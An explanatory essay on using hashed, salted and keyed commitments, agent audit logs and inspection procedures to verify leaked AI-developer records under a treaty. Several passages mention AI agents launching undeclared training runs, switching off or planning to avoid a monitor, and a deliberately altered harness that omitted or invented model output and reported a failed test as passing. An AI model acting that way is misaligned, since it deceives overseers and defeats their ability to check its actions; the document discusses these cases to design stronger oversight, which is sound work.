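A server that hashes every file passing through it keeps people from choosing which of their own files to hash. If they could choose, a manager who ordered a forbidden run could leave out the memo. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose mail gateway hashes every attachment it delivers. The firm says that a person approves every external email. One day its AI agent sends a document to a press address. The agent's log contains an employee's on-screen confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of one. The gateway's entry shows which file went out and to whom, and it doesn't depend on the agent's log.

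A developer's own mail server could do the same for messages between colleagues, which often lack DKIM signatures. But the company's administrators would control that server and could exempt an executive's mailbox. An outside company that hosts the developer's mail could compute the hashes and send the roots itself. That would not help with Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs its own mail service.

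The volume of records is manageable. If 5,000 employees each send 200 emails and chat messages a day, they produce a million records, or about 35 a second over an eight-hour day. Beshane measured how fast one machine could log and sign records. It handled about 27,000 a second when the software issued a receipt before the disk had safely stored the record, and about 240 a second when the software waited for the disk. Waiting is safer, because a record could be lost after an early receipt is issued, and it would still be fast enough for this volume.

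### Drafts, downloads and deletions

Insiders often leak drafts, so a log of only final versions would miss many of the files that matter. A developer could also keep an awkward memo out of such a log by never marking it as final. A document store could hash a version whenever its author shares it or somebody downloads it, and hash a snapshot of every changed file each night. Hashing every keystroke would be excessive. If 10,000 employees each produced 50 such versions a day, the hashes would take up 16 megabytes a day.

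Downloads need their own hashes because many programs build a new PDF each time, with a new creation date inside it. The copy on the engineer's drive might then differ from every version in the store. If the store hashes each PDF when it is downloaded, the log will contain the hash of that exact copy.

Companies also delete old records, sometimes because privacy law requires it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, keeps its log's hash chain verifiable after such deletions. It erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, and it adds an entry recording the deletion. A treaty log built this way could authenticate an insider's copy of a record, given the record's salt, even after the developer had lawfully erased the original.

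### One standard form for each file

Two files can look identical on screen but have different hashes because one has an extra space at the end of a line. Hammant, who is developing a tool to check printed documents by their hashes, simplifies the text before hashing it. His rules remove spaces at the start and end of each line, reduce several spaces between words to one, and keep blank lines. Two scans of the same receipt should then give the same hash if the software reads every character correctly.

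Simplifying also discards information. In some programming languages the spaces at the start of a line change what the code does, and plain text leaves out charts and tracked changes. A developer could therefore commit to both the exact file and its simplified text. A match on the exact file would prove that nothing had changed, and the text could still match if somebody had saved the memo in another format.

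Structured data has a similar problem. A compute-allocation table might list "chips: 4000, days: 30" in one copy and "days: 30, chips: 4000.0" in another, giving the two copies different hashes even though their content is the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with a strict form of CBOR, a compact data format, that fixes the field order and number format. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses a standardised form of JSON, a common text format, for the same purpose. Either could work if the treaty named one in advance. The inspector would need separate software that produces the same bytes, and NovaFabric does not yet have a second implementation to test against.

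Removing secrets from a record can also stop a leaked copy from matching the committed hash. NovaFabric scans its records for passwords and access keys and masks them. In a test it masked all 14 kinds of planted credential, but an early version also destroyed three of nine harmless strings, including a software version identifier. If a developer hashed only the masked record, an insider's unmasked copy would not match. The developer would have to hash the original before masking it, then hash the masked version separately.

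### Estonia's state registries

Estonia's Keyless Signature Infrastructure is the best-known example of hashing official records on a large scale. According to Hammant's second-hand account, Estonia put the system into production in 2012. It now protects the state's healthcare, property, business and succession registries, as well as its digital court system and official gazette. Each record gets a timestamp and an inclusion proof.

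Estonia's experience suggests that a large institution can hash its records routinely, but its registries are an easier case than a developer's files. A property title has a fixed format and an owner with a reason to notice if it is missing, whereas nobody outside the developer would notice a missing memo. Hammant also points out that only about ten government-controlled computers determine what enters the Estonian log. Rival states would want to control some of those computers themselves.

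### Audit trails for AI agents

AI agents, which are models connected to tools, now write code, start computing jobs and send messages. An insider might leak the transcript of an agent that launched an undeclared training run or switched off a monitor. Several groups published tamper-evident logs for agents in 2026, and hashing added very little overhead.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small program that records each step of a workflow in a hash chain. A step can be a source document, a data transformation, a model's output or a person's approval, and each entry links to the entries it relied on. The program can log a document's hash instead of its content. Such a log could link the disputed total in the engineer's summary to the chip-use data behind it.

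AuditWeave logged an event in 22 microseconds and checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.2 seconds. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the program detected every change. A hash chain guarantees that result mathematically, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. They did not test whether the program detects an owner rebuilding the whole chain, because Nakrani leaves depositing hashes elsewhere to future work.

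Agent Flight Recorder deposits its Merkle roots on a public blockchain. It took 48 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. A hash chain alone missed changes to the final event because no later entry depended on it. A Merkle tree detected those changes too, but only the deposited roots exposed a second, conflicting version of the log. Nearly all the test data was artificial, and only 38 events came from a real coding agent.

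Bindschaedler and colleagues also calculated the cost of depositing roots more often. If an agent acts once a second, depositing a root every 1,000 events leaves the newest entries open to change for about 17 minutes. Depositing one every ten events shortens this to ten seconds. On a low-cost blockchain, the shorter interval raises the fees for 100,000 events from $0.23 to $22.95. A developer under a treaty could avoid the fees by sending roots directly to the inspector. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for parties that have not agreed on a neutral recipient.

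Their recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning because, they argue, it varies between model versions, may contain sensitive material, and is sometimes off limits under a model supplier's contract. A treaty log would need to include the reasoning, because it may be the most revealing part of a leaked transcript. If an agent wrote out a plan to avoid a monitor and the log covered only its actions, the inspector could not authenticate the plan.

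NovaFabric seals a whole agent run into one signed package, which averaged 76 kilobytes in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests. The packages contained all 130 expected calls to the model and all 430 expected calls to tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But on average they held only 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for. For example, NovaFabric can't yet capture the job an agent submits to a cluster's scheduler, which is the event that would show the agent starting a training run.

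An earlier version had a worse fault. It recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals, and gave no error message. An inspector reading such a package might have concluded that nobody had approved the agent's actions, when the software had failed to log the approvals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false package that passes every later check.

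### A second log outside the agent software

A hash chain cannot stop the software that writes a log from recording something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for agent harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. In all 16, the harness wrote the only record of its own activity. The researchers then altered one harness to omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

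A separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record showed what the harness had left out and what it had made up. The ledger also showed that an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had accidentally dropped some of the model's tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs.

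Careful reading is much less reliable than a second log for detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues made subtle changes to 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot them. One model noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the genuine ones. A majority of the human readers noticed 37%. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

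In the hardest case, the harness reported a failed software test as a pass, both to the model and in its own record, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. But the ledger had separately logged the test program's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

These tasks took at most seven minutes, and the method depends on the honesty of whoever runs the ledger. To test that, Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the model supplier's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. An AI developer that runs its own agents on its own models is also the supplier, so its copies would not be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* gives the same warning about logs that stay under the operator's control. Under a treaty, someone other than the developer would have to keep the second set of records. The network taps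 that Cankaya and colleagues propose could provide it if the traffic between agents and models crossed a tapped cable.

### Training records signed by the platform

A company that rents out computing power could also produce the records itself. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built such a service in *AIBoMGen*. A customer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings. The service trains the model in a locked environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of the hashes. The list also covers the logs and performance figures, so it could authenticate a leaked metrics file, which Shavit's training transcript would not include.

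Anyone can later upload a file and the signed list to check whether the hashes match, much as an inspector would with a leaked file. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, but those runs did not vary the size of the files. At two gigabytes a second, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about eight minutes to hash, which is still short compared with a training run of several months.

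The service doesn't let customers run their own code, because that code could bypass the recording, and the prototype supports only simple tasks in one programming framework, TensorFlow. Leading developers write their own training software, so they couldn't use the service in its current form. Many also control their own clusters, whereas the design depends on a neutral platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. The service currently signs all records with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge a record for any customer.

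### What the law requires

Current laws require some AI companies to keep logs and report on safety, but the main duties don't include depositing hashes outside the company. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Zhao notes, this duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection. It also concerns the AI system's operation, so it would not cover a developer's memos about a training run.

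Technical standards may go further than the law. Zhao cites an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that would require agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft creates no legal duty, and its minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closer to requiring the records a treaty would need. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties for developers of large models. According to PolicyRisk's summary, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. They may redact trade secrets and security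 details from what they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years.

Those full versions stay with the developer, so the state would have no earlier hash to check a leaked copy against. The developer could fix this by filing a salted hash of the full version on the day it published the redacted one. The quarterly summaries could also include a Merkle root, though a treaty would need roots far more often.

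New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An outside auditor could hold a developer's roots between visits, but reports and yearly audits do not by themselves establish what the internal records contained on a given day.

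European law offers a reason to deposit hashes voluntarily. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, would have an officially approved provider timestamp its Merkle roots. The timestamped roots would carry a legal presumption of integrity under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic signatures and related services. A developer that claimed that a matching file had been altered would have to overcome that presumption in a European court. Treaty inspectors could rely on a similar rule only if the treaty contained one.

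## How would an inspector match a leaked file to the log?

An inspector would compute a commitment from the leaked file's contents and its salt, then look for the same value in the developer's log. An engineer who copies a training summary from a shared folder probably won't have the salt, because the developer's server keeps it. Without the salt, the inspector can't tell the real summary from a forgery. If the developer used no salts, anyone could check a leaked file, but inspectors could also use the log to guess secrets that nobody had leaked.

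The inspector also needs a list of commitments to search. A signed root alone is enough only if the leaker provides an inclusion proof, which few insiders could get. The developer would therefore have to hand over every commitment along with each root. The length of the list would show roughly how many records the developer creates, unless the developer added dummy entries.

### Guessing a record from its hash

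Suppose the developer's software fills in a standard one-page form after every training run. One copy leaks, so inspectors know the wording of all the others and need to guess only the total computation and the date. A total such as 4.27 × 10²⁵ has three digits and an exponent. There are 900 possible sets of digits, from 1.00 to 9.99. With 20 possible exponents and 365 dates, the number of candidates is

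900 × 20 × 365 = 6,570,000.

An ordinary computer can hash every candidate record in under a second and check which hashes appear in an unsalted log. The inspectors would then know the size and date of every run.

Ed Felten, who later helped design the North Korean escrow, explained this kind of attack in 2012 on the technology blog of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. His example was a hashed Social Security number. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and he wrote that a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. In 2024 FTC staff wrote that faster computers had cut the time to seconds.

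When readers of Felten's post suggested salts, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky replied that systems normally store a salt in plain view next to its hash. Such a salt only stops attackers from preparing a table of hashes in advance. Felten agreed that the protection depends on keeping the added value secret. For a treaty log, it would have to be kept secret from the inspectors, the people a leaker wants to convince.

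Nobody could guess four pages of original prose, but an inspector who already had a document could use an unsalted log to confirm that the developer had it too. For example, a rival government could hash a stolen chip design and learn whether the developer had received the same file.

### Ways to check a file that arrives without its salt

There are at least six ways to deal with the conflict. They differ in who could use the log to guess records and who could block an honest check.

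| Method | Who could guess short records | Who could block a check |
|---|---|---|
| No salt | Anyone with the log | Nobody |
| Salt inside each file | Nobody who lacks the file | Nobody, if the salt survives copying |
| Salts held by a custodian | The custodian, if it also has the log | The custodian |
| Keyed hash with a split key | Inspectors, up to an agreed number of guesses | The developer |
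| Duty to open challenged entries | Nobody | The developer |
| Zero-knowledge answer | Inspectors, up to an agreed number of questions | The developer |

A developer can reasonably leave out the salt for files too large and unpredictable to guess, such as model checkpoints. For documents, the simplest fix is to store the salt inside the file. The developer's document store could write 64 random letters and digits into the footer, so anyone who copied or printed the document would take the salt too.

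Issuers of digital credentials already send salts with the data. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, sets out a standard for signed records whose holders can reveal one field at a time. According to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *SD-JWT Deep Dive*, the issuer signs hashes of the fields and gives the holder each value with its own salt. A graduate could show an employer a degree without revealing a date of birth.

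This works for credentials because the issuer wants the holder to be able to prove claims with them. An AI developer might not want its employees to have that ability, and its software could strip the footer from any copy that leaves the company's systems. Pasting the text into a new document also removes the salt. And if every download had a different salt, the footer could identify the person who leaked the file.

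A custodian, perhaps a neutral government, could hold the salts instead and try each one on the leaked file. This would be quick if the developer first hashed every file and then hashed the result with the salt. The custodian would need only the leaked file's hash, and could try the salts for a year's 365 million records in about a minute. But a custodian that favoured the developer could falsely report that nothing matched, and one that favoured the inspectors could help them guess the contents of records.

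Alternatively, the treaty could oblige the developer to open any entry the inspectors choose. The inspectors wouldn't know which entry to choose, though, because the log is a list of unlabelled values. If the engineer remembers the day someone shared the summary, the developer could load all of that day's records and salts into an isolated auditing room like the one Cankaya proposes for network traffic. Computers there would check every record against its commitment, search for the leaked file and report only whether they found it. A machine that hashes two gigabytes a second could check a million records averaging 100 kilobytes, or 100 gigabytes in total, in under a minute. The developer couldn't leave a record out, because its commitment would then have no opening.

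Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer answer without opening anything. *Zero-Knowledge Sets*, by Micali, Rabin and Kilian, shows how to commit to a set and later prove whether a given item is in it, while revealing nothing else. The commitment hides even the size of the set, and the developer can't prove both answers for the same item. The method also works for a simple database, so an inspector could ask for training run 4127 and receive either its record or a proof that the database contains no such run. Philippe and colleagues suggest structures of this kind for maps with too many points to give each one a leaf.

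Each item needs up to 2*k* hashes and 2*k* modular exponentiations, a slower type of calculation, where *k* is a security setting. With *k* at 256, a million records would take up to 512 million of each. A larger drawback for leaks is that the developer has to see the question, so if inspectors ask about the engineer's summary, the developer learns which document they have.

Inspectors could also extract secrets by asking many questions. Tsao, Yang and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Trust but Verify*, where they designed a similar exchange between ride-hailing companies and city authorities. A company commits to its trip data, then answers the city's queries with proofs that the answers follow from that data. The two sides must agree beforehand which queries are acceptable, because the city could reconstruct the trips from enough accurate answers. The design can add random noise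 to the answers to prevent this. Noise would be useless in a leak dispute, where the answer is yes or no, so a treaty would have to limit the number of questions.

### Checking the engineer's summary with a keyed hash

A keyed hash comes closest to giving both sides what they need. It works like an ordinary hash, except that nobody can compute it without a secret key. The same file always gives the same result, or tag, so the leaker doesn't need to supply a salt. The developer can limit how many guesses the inspectors make if it controls part of the key.

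Cloud storage companies have used this approach for a similar problem. To save space, they keep one copy of identical files, so those files must still match after customers encrypt them. A common method derives the encryption key from the file's own hash, but then anyone can test guesses at the file's contents, at up to 12,000 a second on one processor. At that rate, testing all 6.57 million versions of the run form would take nine minutes. *DupLESS* (Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, 2013) adds a server that helps customers compute the keys and limits how often they can ask. Storing a one-megabyte file took about 17% longer with this system.

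*DupLESS* gives an example limit of two million requests a week, which suits a busy company but would let an inspector try every version of the form in just over three weeks. Inspectors checking leaks need far fewer requests, and with a limit of 100 a day for the whole inspectorate, the same search would take 180 years.

*Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, specifies a keyed hash that two parties compute together. One supplies the input and the other the key, and neither learns what the other supplied. The specification gives the key to one party, but the developer and the inspectors could each hold a share of it. The example below uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Real keys have 77 digits or more. The developer's share is 5 and the inspectors' share is 2, so the full key is 7.

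1. The inspectors hash the leaked summary and convert the hash to a number, 3.
2. They pick a secret random number, 4, and compute 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. They send 12 to the developer.
3. The developer raises 12 to the power of its share, 5. It returns the result, 18, with a proof that it used the right share.
4. The inspectors raise 12 to the power of their own share, 2, and get 6. They multiply 18 by 6, which leaves 16.
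5. They undo the disguise from step 2 by raising 16 to the power of 3, which leaves 2.
6. They hash the summary's hash together with this 2 to get the tag, and search the log for it.

When the developer logged the original in March, it went through the same steps, with the inspectors' server supplying its share. The developer also got 2, because 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 2, so the tags match.

The developer sees only the number 12 during the check. Any other file would also give 12 with a suitable random number in step 2, so the developer can't work out which document the inspectors have, however powerful its computers. But it learns that they are checking something, and the timing alone might help it find the source. The proof in step 3 stops the developer from using a different key to make a genuine file fail. The proof relies on a public key the developer handed over before logging began.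 The inspectors hash the file first because the specification limits inputs to 65,535 bytes.

If the key is split, a thief who steals the log and one share still can't test guesses, but the developer can still refuse to answer. A treaty could divide the key three ways so that any two holders could compute a tag, and a neutral body could then stand in for a developer that refused. But that body could also help the inspectors get around the limit on guesses. Davidson and colleagues say that nobody had analysed the security of their verifiable protocol with multiple keys, so a divided key would need its own analysis.

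The more serious weakness is that the specification uses elliptic curves, which may no longer be secure. If Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice is correct, an inspector with the right method could compute the developer's share from its public key and then make unlimited guesses in private. The developer could switch to a new method for future records, but it couldn't take back the tags inspectors already had. Salted hashes don't have this problem. Even if the curves were broken, a match would still be sound evidence, because the last step is an ordinary hash, so the developer couldn't make a different file fit an old tag.

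Until cryptographers settle that question, a cautious developer would have good reason to store salts inside files and use the auditing room only for copies that had lost their salts. A keyed hash that needs no elliptic curves could also work if the developer loaded the key and the inspectors loaded the file inside the auditing room. The developer would commit to the key in advance so that it couldn't substitute a different one.

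### Screenshots, retyped text and other altered copies

None of these methods can recognise a file that is almost the same as the original. If the engineer photographs her screen, the image's hash won't match any in the log. The inspectors will have to extract the text, hash it, and compare the result with a hash of the document's plain text, assuming the developer committed to one.

The extraction has to be perfect. In four pages, or about 8,000 characters, software that misreads one character in a thousand would make eight mistakes on average and have only a 0.03% chance of making none. An engineer who retyped the summary at home would also have to make no mistakes, and a paraphrase would never match.

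Changes to a file's metadata are easier to reverse. An inspector could restore the original creation date or line breaks, much as Williams reversed the changes that a mail program had made to Hunter Biden's emails. If the file contains its salt, the inspector can try millions of variations on an ordinary computer. With a keyed hash, each variation uses one of the 100 requests allowed each day, so the limit that protects the developer's secrets also makes damaged files harder to repair.

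The auditing room would be better for heavily altered copies, because its computers have the original text to compare. They could find the logged record closest to the leaked one and release only the lines that differ. Suppose the engineer's leaked summary gives a total of twice the treaty limit, and the closest logged record is identical except that its total is half the limit. Somebody may have altered the leaked copy, or the developer may have logged an altered version alongside the real one. The inspectors could then ask for a search of earlier and later days for another version.

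### A separate hash for each paragraph or field

The developer could also make damaged copies easier to check by hashing each paragraph and table cell separately. If each paragraph had 400 characters, the software that misreads one character in a thousand would get about two paragraphs in three exactly right. About 13 of the summary's 20 paragraphs would then match, which would be strong evidence that the photograph showed a real document.

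Hashing each paragraph separately also helps with excerpts and redactions. An engineer might black out her colleagues' names before handing over the summary, and the other paragraphs would still match the log. But each paragraph needs its own salt, because she would have to remove the salts of the paragraphs she had blacked out. If a hidden paragraph contained only a name, and the developer had 5,000 employees, an inspector with its salt could try every name in an instant.

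A leaked file can mislead even if every piece matches the log, because a forger could combine an introduction from one genuine summary with a total from another. To prevent this, the developer could join each document's hashes in a small Merkle tree, as the warhead passports do for each row, and log the root as the document's entry. Inclusion proofs would then show whether the pieces came from the same document and in what order, but not what an excerpt left out. For example, an excerpt might say that a run exceeded the limit but omit the next paragraph, which explains that the text comes from a training exercise.

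Storing the hashes is affordable. If the developer logs 500,000 document versions a day and each has a total of 60 paragraphs and cells, the hashes take up about 960 megabytes a day, or 350 gigabytes a year.

The greater drawback is weaker secrecy, especially with keyed hashes. A total written as three significant digits and one of 20 exponents has only 18,000 possible values, and a date within a given year has 365. If each tag covered one field and its record number, inspectors making 100 guesses a day could find any date within four days and any total within six months. Short fields would therefore need random salts, and keyed hashes would be used only for longer passages.

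Repeated passages reveal information too, because identical text always gives the same tag. If every run summary opened with the same standard paragraph, inspectors could count the runs by counting that paragraph's tag. To prevent this, the developer could list each tag only once a month and change the key every month, but inspectors would then need 12 requests to search a year's log for one paragraph. Even with salted hashes, the number of hashes in a document could show what kind of document it is. The credential standard addresses this by adding false hashes, called decoys, which prevent information from leaking, according to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*.

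In return, the developer could prove facts about individual fields without showing them. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) lets programmers sign software without publishing their identities. Its public list of authorised signers contains only commitments, so outsiders can't confirm a guess about who someone is. A signer proves in less than a millisecond that the commitment on the list and the one on a certificate hide the same identity. A developer could similarly prove that the total in a run summary equals the total in the cluster's own records. However, *Speranza* also relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If someone could break the curve, the developer might be able to open a commitment to a different total.

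### Telling fraud from a fault

Sometimes the developer will open an entry and its own record won't match the commitment. The developer may have replaced the record, but a flipped bit or a new software version that formats the text differently could also cause the mismatch. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A developer that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less to fear from getting caught, but if inspectors treat every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning.

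Hardware errors can explain very few mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to thirty. Even at the higher rate, a thousand devices running all year would have one error about every four years. A developer with that many devices would need another explanation for a dozen mismatches a year, because errors caused by cosmic rays would be too rare to account for them.

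Inspectors can also test for a flipped bit, as Ayer did with the Yeti 2022 log. For a 300-kilobyte file, hashing all 2.4 million versions with one bit flipped takes about six minutes at two gigabytes a second. If one version matches the commitment, it is the text the developer committed to, and the inspectors can see whether the changed bit affected anything important. The developer couldn't fake this result, because the commitment is binding.

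Software faults are likely to be more common and harder to rule out. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are typical. If one opening in a million failed during the tests, ten failures in a thousand real challenges would point to another cause. The parties would also agree on how many faults to tolerate from the inspectors' equipment, because each deliberate error could pass the inspectors one bit of secret information.

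Cankaya leaves the investigation itself to negotiators. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, which a treaty could adapt to a disputed record:

1. **Ask for clarification.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could repeat the calculation with separately written software and check that everyone used the same version of the file.
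2. **Investigate the affected part of the log.** Inspectors could open more entries from the same server and period. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they have a facility count its material again. The expense also gives the developer a reason to keep careful records.
3. **Allow more intrusive checks.** The auditing room could release more detail, or people could read the record, beginning with employees who already have access to it.
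4. **Pause some computing.** Baker and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases because of the cost. One disputed memo would hardly justify it without other evidence of a dangerous training run.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** This discourages a developer from hiding one large violation behind many small, ambiguous ones.

Each step would need a deadline, or the developer could leave a mismatch under investigation for years. Cankaya wants the process always to end by attributing the failure to technical error or malice, but this may be impossible if the developer has lost both the record and the server's error logs. The treaty would need a rule for such cases.

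### What inspectors could conclude from each result

A developer's refusal to open the log entry is easier to interpret than a mismatch, because refusing is a choice. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal a violation of procedure. A developer might have an innocent reason to refuse, such as customers' medical data in the record, so the inspectors should first offer to examine the record in the auditing room. If the developer still refused, they could apply the presumption without waiting for a court order.

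Under Cankaya's rule, a developer fails the challenge if it can't produce the data. For documents, this would be fair only during an agreed retention period, because privacy law may later require the developer to delete them. After the original is deleted, inspectors can still check a leaked copy if the copy contains its salt or the log uses a keyed hash.

| Result | What inspectors can conclude | What they still don't know |
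|---|---|---|
| The whole file matches | The developer had this exact text by the date of the root | Whether the text is true and who approved it |
| Some paragraphs match | Those passages were in the developer's records | Whether the missing or altered parts change the meaning |
| The auditing room finds a near match | The leaked file closely resembles a real record, and the room can show where they differ | Who made the changes, and whether the log contains another version |
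| Nothing matches | The log has no entry for this exact text | Whether the file is forged, altered or simply missing from the log, which depends on coverage |
| The developer refuses to open an entry | The developer has broken the procedure, and inspectors may presume a violation if the treaty allows it | What the record says |
| The developer has lost the original | The developer has failed the challenge if the retention period is still running | Whether the loss was deliberate |
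| The developer's record doesn't match its commitment | The record has changed, or the developer's software hashed it incorrectly | Whether the cause was fraud or a fault, until the agreed procedure is complete |

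## What would the log miss or wrongly vouch for?

A log would miss records that nobody made or that the developer kept out of it, so a genuine leak might match nothing in the log. It could also include a false record that somebody planted before it was logged, so a forgery might match. These failures fall into four kinds.

| Failure | Example | Best countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a record | A manager orders the run by phone or in a disappearing message | Block large computing jobs that have no written approval in the log |
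| The developer kept the record off the log | The run takes place on exempt chips or an undeclared cluster | Compare the log with power use, network traffic and staff accounts |
| The hash came late, or the record is gone | The developer deletes the summary and only its hash remains | Fixed deadlines and a sealed backup |
| Somebody committed a false record on time | An employee plants a forged summary in March and leaks it in September | Look for traces of the same event in systems the author didn't control |

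### What a failed match means

Suppose inspectors receive 200 leaked files, 100 genuine and 100 forged. Coverage, the share of the developer's relevant records that it committed to the log, is 60%, so 60 of the genuine files match the log and 40 don't. If forgeries never match, 140 files fail to match, and 40 of those are genuine. A file that fails to match therefore still has a 40/140, or 29%, chance of being genuine.

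In general, if *p* is the probability that the file is genuine before the check and *c* is the coverage, the probability after a failed match is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

If the starting odds are even, this simplifies to (1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*). The other columns show how the answer changes if inspectors have reason to trust or doubt the source.

| Coverage | Even odds before the check | 80% likely to be genuine | 20% likely to be genuine |
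|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 78% | 18% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% | 1% |

A failed match is strong evidence of forgery if the log covers 95% of the developer's records, but almost no evidence if it covers 10%. Even at 95%, it isn't enough for inspectors to dismiss a source they already had good reason to believe.

These figures hold only if every logged file arrives intact. If coverage is 95% but only 70% of leaked copies are clean enough to match, a genuine file has a 66.5% chance of matching. The probability that a file that fails to match is genuine rises from 5% to 25%.

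The developer has the most control over what the log covers, because it decides which servers hash their files and where staff write sensitive documents. It also has a reason to leave out the records an insider would leak. Suppose a log covers 95% of all records but only 20% of memos about forbidden runs, and a leaked memo about such a run has no match in the log. An inspector who started at even odds and used the overall figure would give the memo a 5% chance of being genuine, but the correct figure is 44%. A guilty developer could log millions of harmless emails, advertise its high coverage and then cite the failed match as proof of forgery. Inspectors therefore need a separate coverage estimate for each kind of record, and they can't rely on the developer to supply it.

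### Orders that nobody wrote down

A log can't contain unrecorded conversations, and some written messages are deleted soon after they are sent. In an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) restated its earlier finding, based on witnesses and documents, that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant business messages employees sent on Google Chat. In a separate case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. But he declined to impose sanctions, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*, because he could find Google liable without presuming that the deleted chats were unfavourable to it.

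Google's employees used the company's own chat system, which could have hashed each message as they posted it. The deleted messages would then at least have left hashes behind. If employees use a private app such as Signal, the company's servers never handle the messages and can't hash them.

Disappearing messages are also at issue in a lawsuit between two leading AI developers. In a court brief, OpenAI (2026) accused Elon Musk's company xAI of systematically destroying evidence. It submitted a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He called disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company" and said Musk set the messages between the two of them to delete within a week. He also said that executives set more sensitive messages to delete sooner, and that staff used email much less than at any other company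 he had worked for. These are a rival's allegations, and the witness now works for OpenAI. But the brief also quotes a Delaware court's 2022 conclusion, from Twitter's lawsuit against Musk, that Signal messages had probably been lost to automatic deletion. By late May 2026, xAI and its co-plaintiff X had produced ten emails written by Musk and none of his Signal messages, according to OpenAI's filing in MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026).

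If xAI's staff did work this way, even a complete log of its email could have contained little of what its leaders decided.

Government officials do this too, which matters for a treaty that covers state laboratories. In *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*, Burris quotes a federal judge's finding that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the US disaster agency FEMA, deleted Signal messages with "intent to deprive" the plaintiffs of them. Evans had shortened the deletion timer on one chat after the plaintiffs named her as a defendant. The judge therefore allowed the plaintiffs a presumption that the lost messages were unfavourable to the government.

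Such a presumption can be hard to obtain, because someone first has to show that there was evidence to lose. In October 2026 another judge was leaning against sanctioning Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, although its chief executive had posted about using "Signal with disappearing messages". According to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026), the judge called the post "admittedly problematic" but didn't see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence. Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty with an order that left no trace.

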